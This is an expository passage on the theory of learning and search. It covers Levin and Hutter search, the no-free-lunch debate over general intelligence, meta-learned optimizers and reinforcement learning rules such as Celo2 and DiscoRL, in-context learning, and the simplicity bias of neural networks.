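On a single processor, the search can proceed in phases. In phase i, each program of length l runs for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, so in phase 12 a 2-bit program runs for 1,024 steps and a 10-bit program runs for four. If no program passes the test, each runs for twice as many steps in the next phase.

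The guarantee follows from the share of running time each program gets. If a program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the steps to test its answer, the whole search takes at most 2ˡ · t steps when the programs run in parallel, even if nobody knows in advance which program that is. But for a 50-bit solver the factor is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so if the solver would take a microsecond by itself, the search could take about 36 years. Most useful programs need much more than 50 bits, which is roughly six characters of text.

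The factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem. Suppose the answer is 100 bits long and a 50-bit program finds it in a million steps. Trying every possible answer would take up to 10³⁰ tests, while Levin search takes about 10²¹ steps. If the answer is 10 bits longer, there are 1,024 times as many possible answers, but Levin search slows down only as much as the 50-bit program does.

Without the test, Levin search would be useless, since a short program that prints "0" would end the search almost at once. The need for a test also means that the method does not apply directly to finding the maximum of an unknown function, because a score of 87 doesn't show whether another option scores 88. A needle function does have a test, because only the needle scores 1, but Levin search still has no advantage if it can only evaluate the function. A program that prints the needle's position among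 a million options needs about 20 bits, and 2²⁰ is about a million, so the search is no faster than trying every option.

Combining solvers hurts performance much more than combining predictors does. Under log loss, a Bayesian mixture that starts with equal weights on 1,000 predictors has a total loss at most about 6.9 nats higher than the best predictor's. Solvers' outputs, such as proofs, can't be averaged the way forecasts can. If 1,000 solvers share a computer equally and only one of them works, finding the answer takes 1,000 times as long as running that solver alone.

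### Must the slowdown be so large?

Hutter's algorithm replaces most of the multiplicative slowdown with a delay at the start. Given a specification of the problem, it searches all possible proofs for ones showing that a program meets the specification within a stated time. It spends 10 percent of its effort on this search, 10 percent on calculating the time limits, and 80 percent on running the program with the lowest limit found so far. Its total running time is at most a constant plus about five times the limit of any program that has such a proof, if that limit is quick to calculate. Because it relies on proofs instead of testing answers, it also handles problems whose answers are slow to check. The constant, however, grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives more than 10³⁰² steps. He presents the theorem as a warning against ignoring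 constants.

Levin suspects that the constants need not be large, though he admits this is only a feeling. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet prove theorems, so people must have fairly efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing. He asks whether some algorithm for a universal search problem (one to which all others reduce) is so good that no rival is ten times faster, even on a selected infinite set of cases, and nobody knows the answer. The complexity theorist Luca Trevisan has examined whether the slowdown must grow exponentially with program length, according to ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search*.

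People also learn from earlier problems, so their success doesn't show that a small constant is available from the start. Learning can reduce the slowdown by giving useful programs shorter codes. If earlier problems supply parts that shorten a solver's description from 50 bits to 20, the slowdown factor falls from about 10¹⁵ to about 10⁶, making the search about a billion times faster. This idea goes back to Solomonoff, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) develops it for AI agents built on language models. Its main theorem is that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data contain about the solution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* uses a similar measure to bound how much better another predictor can do than Solomonoff induction. Each bit of information can reduce prediction loss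 by at most one bit, whereas in search it can halve the time.

Achille and Soatto show that learning cannot save more bits than the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the tasks and data. A simple source therefore leaves little to learn, and if the data came from the universal distribution, past problems would not help with new ones. This leads them to doubt that simplicity makes learning more effective. The result concerns tasks with a reliable test, and they acknowledge that most real problems also require learning what counts as a good answer.

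Achille and Soatto's analysis implies that a model that reasons at length before answering can sometimes save time by abandoning an attempt and starting again. Suppose a model solves a problem in 100 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes on forever. Letting each attempt run to its end takes infinitely long on average, but stopping after 100 steps and starting again takes about 111 steps. If nobody knows the right cutoff, a program can divide its time among several attempts, much as Levin search does. Achille and Soatto also warn that with unlimited computing power a model could solve every task whose answers can be checked by brute force, without having learned anything, so they want researchers to measure success per unit of time.

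### Do the theorems rule out general intelligence?

The no-free-lunch theorems, sometimes cited as proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot exist, rule it out only if "general" means doing at least as well as every rival on every possible problem. They don't rule out a system that does well on a wide range of problems with some structure in common, or one that can learn almost anything given enough time.

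*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) infers from the no-free-lunch theorems that learning can be general only relative to a distribution of tasks. This is right if every logically possible task counts, but a learner may do badly only on tasks that nobody will ever set.

The disagreement became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept, because people use it for human intelligence, which is highly specialized. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough positions to search far ahead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some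 extent in the problems it is learning to solve, but argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers both brains and today's large AI models to be approximately such systems. He also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

LeCun and three colleagues replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, its finite memory, time and attention confine it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel that their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their blind spots.

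This is a good answer to the argument from computability. Given enough time, Levin search can also solve any checkable problem that some program solves, and it needs no learning. But it might take 36 years to do a microsecond's work, and people hope AGI will be much faster than that. In a related point quoted by a commenter under an AISafety.info article, the researcher David Dalrymple argues that brute force is already as good as any other method in the worst case. That standard is therefore too easy to meet, and the difficult problem is to do well on average over a realistic range of cases.

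Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that breadth is infeasible. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform it. But this assumes that every task needs its own share. A child who learns long multiplication doesn't have to study each pair of numbers separately, and the route-finding program A* needs no extra code for each new pair of cities. The argument is convincing only when tasks have little in common.

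Their empirical evidence is more persuasive. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the same parameters. AlphaFold, built specifically to predict protein structures, greatly improved on earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. But they make an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialized part, as many large models do, so one system might still do both jobs. The no-free-lunch theorems don't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about engineering and the meaning of "general".

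Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which would be able to learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. This is closer to Hassabis's position than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both sides care about what a system can learn. The difference is that Goldfeder and colleagues would measure a system by how fast it learns, while Hassabis says only "enough time".

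AISafety.info gives the most common reply to the impossibility argument. An AGI has to work only in our universe, which is far from random, so it can do badly in worlds without that structure. This answers the claim that breadth is impossible, but some searches are hard even in a structured world. A login page that accepts one password in a million, for example, is a needle function by design. Needle functions have structure and are still hard to search, so a commenter on the forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* goes too far by claiming that "any" structure is enough for Occam's razor to work.

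The post suggests getting breadth by collecting specialized algorithms into one large program. If the program can recognize which kind of problem it has, it can run the right specialist with little delay. Each specialist takes up space, but returns diminish because performance has a limit; a calculator, for example, can't be right more than 100 percent of the time. So the post argues that, with enough resources, a general program can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on any task. This works for tasks that someone has prepared for. Another commenter observes that a chess program gains much of its advantage from work done beforehand, such as tables of good opening moves, and that no program can store tables for every possible game. But a general program could learn the rules of a new game and then do the preparation itself. It would start its first game later, and from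 then on could play as well as the specialist on the same hardware.

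## Learning the learning rule

A program could learn an inductive bias from past problems and use it on new ones, but the counting argument behind the no-free-lunch theorems applies there too. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* includes a theorem showing this for learning across tasks.

Suppose there are N problems, and the answer to each is a function that gives one of k labels to each of n inputs. There are kⁿ such functions. If every series of N functions is equally likely, then even after the learner has seen the first m answers in full, the next function is equally likely to be any of the kⁿ. We can prove this by treating the whole series as one large function, whose inputs are places in the series and whose labels are complete functions. Of the (kⁿ)ᴺ⁻ᵐ ways to continue after m problems, exactly (kⁿ)ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ start with any given function.

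Eight kinds of oatmeal can be divided into tasty and not tasty in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Suppose nine people have labeled all eight kinds, and each liked exactly the hot ones. If every combination of people's labels was equally likely at the start, all 256 divisions remain equally likely for a tenth person. Anyone who expects the tenth person to like hot oatmeal too is assuming that people have similar tastes.

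Learning a bias therefore requires another bias. In a trained optimizer, much of this second bias comes from the design, which determines what information the rule receives and what form its updates can take. The experiments suggest that these design choices matter at least as much as the number of practice tasks.

### Inside a trained optimizer

Celo2, the rule that Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained on four tiny image tasks, updates a weight matrix in five steps:

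1. For each parameter, collect its current value, its gradient, three running averages of the gradient, a running average of the squared gradient, and some averages over its row and column. The three gradient averages reach back roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.
2. Divide each of these inputs by its typical size across the matrix.
3. Feed them to a small network with two hidden layers of eight units, which returns one number per parameter as the proposed change.
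4. Adjust the matrix of proposed changes so that a few directions do not dominate it, which is called orthogonalization, and rescale it to a standard size.
5. Multiply the result by a step size that the user chooses, and subtract it from the parameters.

The rule applies the same small network to every parameter in every matrix, so it can be trained on tiny models and then run on one with a billion parameters. Only the third step is learned, and people wrote the others. Adam still updates some parameters, such as biases.

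The outer loop has to find good weights φ for the small network. Differentiating through a whole training run is unreliable, because over thousands of steps the gradients tend to explode or vanish. The outer loop tries random changes instead. It draws a small random change ε with variance σ², trains one copy of a practice model using φ + ε and another using φ − ε, and compares their losses. The average of

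ε · [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

over many draws estimates the slope of the loss. Moudgil and colleagues use a refinement that makes this comparison every 50 steps and replaces the first ε with the sum of all the changes so far in the run, so that the estimate includes the delayed effects of earlier changes. After 100,000 rounds they freeze φ.

The practice runs last between 100 and 2,000 steps. The outer loop uses four tasks and randomly rescales the practice models' parameters to simulate a larger set of tasks. Without this rescaling, the rule's loss on a language model with 30 million parameters rose from 3.81 to 4.42.

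### How far trained optimizers carry

With VeLO, presented in 2022, Luke Metz and colleagues tried to make a learned optimizer work on many kinds of task by scaling up its meta-training. They meta-trained it on thousands of tasks for 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), which Moudgil and colleagues put at about ten times the computation used for GPT-3. VeLO chooses its own step sizes, and the user only has to tell it how long training will last. It beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks, but Moudgil and colleagues report that it failed on models with more than 600 million parameters and that, in their tests on Atari games, it stalled far below a tuned version of Adam. Rezk and colleagues (2023) tested it independently in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* and found that it did need tuning for particular problems and was neither reliably better nor faster than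 its hand-written competitors.

Celo2 was trained on far less than VeLO but generalized further beyond its training. Moudgil and colleagues used it to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of the longest run used to train Celo2 itself. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, although VeLO's own training had included ImageNet and runs of up to 200,000 steps.

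The design seems to explain much of the difference. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user, whereas its predecessor Celo learned that too and did not generalize to large models. Rescaling the output also lowered the loss on the small language model from 3.96 to 3.81, and dropping the separate magnitude that earlier rules predicted for each parameter lowered it from 3.90 to 3.81. *Celo* (2025) had already reported that design has a large effect when practice lengths are equal. When both optimizers were meta-trained on runs of 5,000 steps and tested on runs of 10,000, Celo scored 1.85 on average over the middle half of the results, and a small version of VeLO scored 0.34.

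Comparing Muon with a variant of Celo2 isolates what the learned part contributes. Muon is a recent hand-written rule that orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient. The Celo2 variant orthogonalizes the small network's output instead and is otherwise identical. Moudgil and colleagues used both to train GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the learned rule ended up about as good as the hand-written one, with final losses of 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon.

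Huang and colleagues got more out of the same architecture by changing how it practises. Practice runs normally start from a fresh model, so the rule sees the beginning of training over and over and the later stages seldom. Their method, ELO, saves the practice model at its lowest loss and starts most later runs from there. By itself, this made meta-training unstable, because an untrained rule soon goes wrong in those later stages. ELO therefore begins by imitating a hand-written rule. Its meta-loss is

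(1 − α) · (difference from the hand-written rule's update) + α · (loss on the task),

with α rising from 0 to 1. Muon worked best as the model to imitate for Celo2, and Adam for an older design without orthogonalization.

The resulting rule, ELO-Celo2, needed less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training. It reached a lower loss than Adam and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. The table compares ELO-Celo2's ImageNet results with those of the rule in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, which stores averages of the gradient over separate periods and uses a network with about 37,000 parameters to weight them.

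| Trained rule | Task | Trained rule's result | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELO-Celo2 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (accuracy) | 76.1% | Adam 75.8% |
| ELO-Celo2 | ImageNet, vision transformer (accuracy) | 76.4% | Adam 74.0% |
| Gradient-history rule | Small BERT language model (loss) | 3.46 | Adam 3.81 |
| Gradient-history rule | Small GPT language model (loss) | 4.25 | Adam 4.27 |
| Gradient-history rule | CIFAR-100 images, vision transformer (accuracy) | 31.1% | Adam 27.6%, gradient descent with momentum 32.5% |
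| Gradient-history rule | Nine graph tasks (mean accuracy) | 76.5% | Adam 73.8%, gradient descent with momentum 73.0% |

The two halves of the table are not equally reliable. Huang and colleagues tuned Adam carefully, though they left Muon out of the ImageNet comparison. The gradient-history rule was compared with Adam at Adam's default settings, so tuning Adam might shrink the rule's lead. In those tests, Adam also trained the input and output layers of both language models. When the rule trained every parameter, each step on the GPT model took 2.3 times as long as with Adam.

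Model size is still the weak point. Huang and colleagues concede that their rules generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-written ones. They expect larger-scale meta-training to help, which is plausible, but VeLO is a reason not to rely on scale alone.

### A reinforcement learning rule found by machine

The rules so far take the loss as given. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets only rewards, and its designer has to decide what it should predict and how each reward should change those predictions. A learned rule can also make these decisions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) meta-trained such a rule on toy environments and found that it also worked modestly well on Atari video games.

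The much larger successor is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. Each agent's network produces action probabilities and further predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the learned rule, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and returns a target for each output. The agent then moves its outputs towards the targets. The outer loop differentiates through these adjustments to estimate how changing the rule would affect the agents' later rewards. The extra predictions came to carry information about upcoming events, such as large rewards.

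Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari games to find one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, and tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to find Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which they hadn't used to find either one. They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that it improved with more, and more varied, training environments. Finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

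Other researchers have since tested Disco103 under conditions less like those it practiced in. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used it to train small agents for 4 million steps on two control tasks and four Atari games. DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, scored higher on four of the six. On Breakout, Disco103 averaged 1.6 points, DQN 9.2 and an untrained rule 1.4. Breakout was one of Disco103's practice games, but its practice agents saw the screen and trained for at least 20 million steps, while Gaspard's read the console's 128 bytes of memory. Where a learned rule works well thus depends on the kind of agent and the length of training as well as on the game.

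Disco103 has a memory that lasts through an agent's training, and it works well with rewards on unfamiliar scales. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested it on Catch, a simple game of intercepting a falling object, with all rewards multiplied by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. Disco103 learned the game at every scale, but when Luo erased its memory after each update, it failed with the smaller rewards.

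Luo also swapped the controls partway through training. Disco103 led DQN by 0.52 in average score after the swap, but this apparent advantage came from the data each algorithm kept. DQN was learning from a larger store of past experience, most of it from before the swap. With stores of equal size, DQN led by 0.09, and when Luo emptied the stores at the swap, DQN led by 0.32.

The agents used to train Disco103 acted alone. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired it with teammates that were learning at the same time. With unfamiliar teammates in the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 scored 10.0 and the hand-designed algorithm MAPPO scored 3.0, down from 18.5 with its usual teammate. In a short navigation test, a team containing a Disco103 agent improved by 1.07 points, but the agent did 0.12 points worse than before when paired with its original,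 untrained teammate. With eight times as much training, Disco103 came out ahead of MAPPO on that task, so a short test could have given the wrong ranking.

### Learning from examples in the input

A network can also adapt without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, a language model shown a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, will usually continue with the French. The learning rule is then implicit in the fixed weights, but this leaves open whether the network carries it out by something like gradient descent.

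Training shapes this hidden rule through the tasks it supplies. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) treats each task θ as a random draw from a distribution over tasks. Under log loss, the best possible forecast of an answer y to a question x is then

P(y | x, examples) = Σ P(θ | examples) · P(y | x, θ),

a mixture of the training tasks in which each one counts according to how well it explains the examples.

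This formula can give a wrong forecast when the training tasks are few. Suppose a network trains on draws from just two kinds of urn, equally common, one with 50 percent white balls and one with 90 percent. It is then given 100 draws from a new urn, and 70 are white. Those draws are about 1,260 times more probable from the first kind of urn than from the second, so the ideal forecast for the next ball is 0.50. More draws with the same proportion would push the forecast even closer to 0.50. A network trained on urns of every proportion would ideally follow Laplace's rule and forecast 71/102, or about 0.70.

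In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to work out a linear function from examples, and varied how many different functions occurred in training. With few functions, the transformers behaved like the ideal mixture of only those functions and failed on new ones. Above a certain number, they behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method for linear functions in general, and succeeded on new ones too.

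The second outcome is surprising because even a long list of training functions is finite, and the ideal mixture gives every function outside the list a probability of zero. The transformers handled new functions by departing from the best possible forecast for their training tasks, so the list alone cannot explain their success. Some of the bias came from the network and the way it trains, as one would expect from the theorem about learning across tasks.

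*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai et al., 2023) proves that a single transformer can also choose between learning methods by running several on the examples in its input and, in effect, cross-validating them. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, though the paper's experiments suggest that trained transformers can make such choices too.

In-context learning therefore resembles meta-induction but lacks its guarantee. A network that computed the mixture exactly would have a regret of at most ln(1/w) on a task that made up a share w of its training. Real training only reduces the average regret over tasks. If that average is R, the expected regret on that task is at most R/w. For R = 2 and a task that made up a thousandth of training, the limit is 6.9 for the exact mixture and 2,000 for the trained network. If the task never occurred in training,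 the average implies no limit. Meta-induction avoids this gap because its weights follow an explicit formula on every input. A transformer might follow such a formula closely on familiar inputs and deviate from it on others.

### Practising on the output of programs

If variety matters most, the widest practice set would be the output of all computer programs. A predictor minimizes log loss on the output of randomly chosen programs by matching the distribution of that output, so a network trained on enough of it should move towards a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random programs in a very simple language. They found that larger networks predicted better and that some of what the networks learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

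Training on random programs is inefficient, however, because few of them print anything worth learning. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second network to write the programs. Both networks start from random weights. In each round the generator writes programs, a simple universal machine runs them, and the learner trains to predict each byte of their output. Every string the generator can write is a valid program that runs without error.

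The difficult part was deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes. They settled on

r = |g · Pδ|,

where g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's output, δ is how far the learner's weights have moved since halfway through training so far, and P rescales each weight's contribution as Adam would. Output that the learner has mastered gives a gradient close to zero. Random bytes give a gradient that points in no consistent direction, so it should hardly line up with δ. The reward is high for programs that extend what the learner has recently been learning. A penalty also keeps the generator from straying too far from a fixed distribution that favours short programs, much like Solomonoff's.

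The learner never trained on natural data. Cowsik and colleagues nonetheless tested it on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, and fitted its loss on each to

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation, E is the level at which the loss would flatten out, and α governs how quickly it gets there. The loss fell predictably on all these kinds of data, with values of α comparable to those from training on natural data directly. Without any change to its weights, the learner also picked up new tasks from examples in its input. Programs from a fixed distribution that favours short ones produced much slower improvement, although they came from the same language. Practice on randomly generated grammars helped a great deal with text and code but less consistently with other data.

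A similar α means a similar *rate* of improvement, not an equally low loss. Practice on programs cannot teach a network which French word means "bread". Natural data also slightly influenced the experiment, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA. Access to every program did not remove the need for a bias. The slow progress with the fixed distribution suggests that the choice of programs mattered a great deal, and people picked the reward that guided that choice after trying several others on a small scale.

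Gaspard's experiment with DiscoRL's method applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, replacing the human-designed games used for practice with sixteen in which random neural networks set the rules and rewards. After 225 million steps of practice, the learned rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. On four random games held out from practice, it closed 96 percent of the gap between random play and DQN. It scored below DQN on all six human-designed games. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, near DQN's average of 297, but the other two scored 19 and 34. The random games all gave a reward at every step and ended after exactly 128 steps, but in Acrobot, one of the human-designed games, an agent must swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up momentum before its actions bring any benefit. The rule's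 agents had almost never managed this after 500,000 steps, but four of the five had by 4 million.

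## Which functions neural networks favour

Ordinary neural networks generalize without meta-training. A network trained from random weights on a single set of labeled photographs classifies new photographs well. The bias that makes this possible must come from the network's design, gradient descent, or both.

A small class of possible rules cannot explain why neural networks generalize. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, and popular networks still fit the training set almost perfectly. With the true labels, the same networks did well on both training and test images, even without the usual safeguards against overfitting. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that gradient descent also cannot be limited to a small part of a large class, because then it could not have fit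 the random labels. The explanation must be that, among the many rules that fit the data, training arrives at some far more often than others.

### Counting functions and counting settings

A network's parameters determine its function, meaning the output it gives for every possible input. Many parameter settings give the same function, and the number varies enormously between functions. This is easy to see in a network small enough that every setting can be counted.

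Suppose that bowls of oatmeal are hot or cold and bright or dull. There are four kinds of bowl and 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them. The network has two hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies the two features (1 for hot or bright, 0 for cold or dull) by two weights, adds a constant, and returns 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The output unit does the same with the two hidden units' results, and a final 1 means "tasty". If each of the nine numbers can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 settings. Five of the 16 functions show how unevenly the settings are spread:

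| Function | Share if all functions count equally | Parameter settings | Share of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tasty | 6.25% | 11,458 | 58.2% |
| Always tasty | 6.25% | 5,100 | 25.9% |
| Tasty if hot or bright, or both | 6.25% | 281 | 1.4% |
| Tasty if hot | 6.25% | 273 | 1.4% |
| Tasty if hot or bright, but not both | 6.25% | 10 | 0.05% |

All 16 functions occur, so this network can fit any labeling. The unevenness comes largely from redundancy. The output unit has 27 settings, and in 12 of them it returns 0 whatever the hidden units output, so the hidden units' six numbers can take any values. This alone accounts for 12 × 3⁶ = 8,748 of the settings for "never tasty".

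Now suppose that a cold, dull bowl was not tasty, while a cold, bright one and a hot, dull one were. Two functions fit these results, and they disagree about hot, bright bowls. If the two functions count equally, a hot, bright bowl is as likely to be tasty as not. But 281 of the 291 settings that fit predict "tasty", so a setting picked at random from them predicts "tasty" with a probability of 97 percent. The no-free-lunch theorem still holds. If the true function is "hot or bright, but not both", the same procedure is wrong about hot, bright bowls 97 percent of the time, and its average error over all 16 labelings is 1/2.

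The function with the most settings is sometimes not the one people would call simplest. If both cold bowls were bad and the hot, dull one was tasty, the candidates are "tasty if hot", with 273 settings, and "tasty if hot and dull", with 291, so the network slightly favours the longer rule.

### Why a wide network can learn from modest data

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turn the redundancy argument into a theorem. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels. A wider "student" network learns by *guess and check*, repeatedly drawing all its weights at random until they fit every training example.

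Let p be the probability that one draw gives exactly the teacher's function. On average, guess and check needs at most 1/p draws, so it in effect chooses from about 1/p rules fixed before anyone saw the data. As with empirical risk minimization, the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. With more than

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples, the student's error is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

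In a network with one hidden layer, a draw reproduces the teacher if some of the student's hidden units copy the teacher's and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero, which makes their incoming weights irrelevant. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has three hidden units, the student has 1,000, and each weight has 16 possible values. The student has 101,000 weights, but only 1,300 of them have to be right, so p is at least 16⁻¹³⁰⁰. About 36,000 examples then guarantee an error below 10 percent with 95 percent probability. A bound that counted every weight would require 2.8 million examples.

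This explains how a network can have far more parameters than it needs and still generalize, if a narrow teacher exists. It doesn't describe real training, because guess and check might need 10¹⁵⁶⁵ draws here.

### Weakening the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias and examined how generalization changed. Their main network had ten layers and took seven yes-or-no inputs, which gives 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. To measure a function's complexity K, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives low values to strings with repeated patterns.

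A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as K rose. The rate of that fall is crucial because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions that are 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times more likely.

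Mingard and colleagues could change the rate because their network used tanh units, for which larger random weights weaken the bias. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the levels of complexity were almost equally likely. At a standard deviation of 8, most of the probability went to complex functions, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

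They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 sets of starting weights. On simple targets, the version with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. On very complex targets, both did badly. A control that chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Mingard and colleagues also tried excluding functions above a chosen complexity. Raising that limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the control's errors but hardly affected the strongly biased network, because its bias already made such complex functions unlikely.

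Larger starting weights also change how gradient descent proceeds, so this comparison alone cannot show that the uneven map from parameters to functions is responsible. Mingard and colleagues provided better evidence with a calculation that involves no gradient descent. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random sampling by an estimate of how likely functions at that level were to fit the training data. For both versions, the result predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be.

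On two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), larger starting weights again led to worse generalization. There are too many possible functions on images to repeat the full calculation.

### Do real data suit the bias?

A bias towards compressible functions helps only if the right answers are compressible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that they usually are. They first prove a no-free-lunch theorem based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Random labels almost never have a short description, so no classifier with a short description can predict them well. On a million random yes-or-no labels, for example, a classifier that can be written in 10,000 bits almost never beats the log loss of guessing by more than about 1 percent.

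A classifier that predicts labels well can be used to compress them. Goldblum and colleagues did this for several image and tabular datasets and ruled out that the labels were random. But these were standard test datasets, which people tend to assemble because they expect them to contain something learnable. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how common such data are in the world.

They also tested whether a bias designed for one kind of data helps with another. They took tables on subjects such as online clicks and flight delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Convolutional networks are designed for pictures, where nearby pixels are related, but the arrangement of pixels in these images had no meaning. The network still generalized well, and a bound based on how far it could be compressed accounted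 for most of its performance.

Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. GPT-3 had already been trained on human text, so this preference might come from the text.

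To separate the two, they generated ten-symbol sequences with GPT-2 models whose weights were still random. Repetitive sequences came up exponentially more often than others, and more often still after training. So the architecture has some bias of its own, but because complexity was measured only by the length of the repeating block, the result doesn't show that an untrained model favours simple explanations.

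GPT-2 and GPT-3 are far behind current models. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias networks start with.

### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent can have a bias even when the model has just two weights. Suppose the only training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs fit, including (5, 0) and (1, 2), and the training procedure and starting point together determine which one training reaches. With squared error, every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), so training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the solution closest to zero. If it starts at (3, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8).

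Researchers have tested how much this matters in neural networks by comparing trained networks with random ones that happen to fit the same data. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported that the two generalized about equally well. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that weight settings that fit the training data and generalize well take up much more space than those that fit it but generalize poorly. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result holds with a different loss function but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

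Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison between trained and random networks. They trained 2,000 small networks on 16 images to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, the trained networks averaged 83.6 percent on test images, and random networks that fit the training images averaged 82.8 percent. But those starting weights were so large that once a network classified the training images correctly, its loss was very low and training almost stopped. With standard starting weights, the trained networks averaged 96.3 percent, while the random networks' accuracy hardly changed.

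Peleg and Hein could test only very small training sets, because randomly chosen weights almost never fit a large one. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided this limit with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which takes a random walk through the weight settings and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. This lets it estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, including very rare combinations. Every weight in their networks was either −1 or 1. The table gives the results for their basic network, which had about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images, and guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

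| Dataset | Training images | Typical random network that fits | Trained by gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
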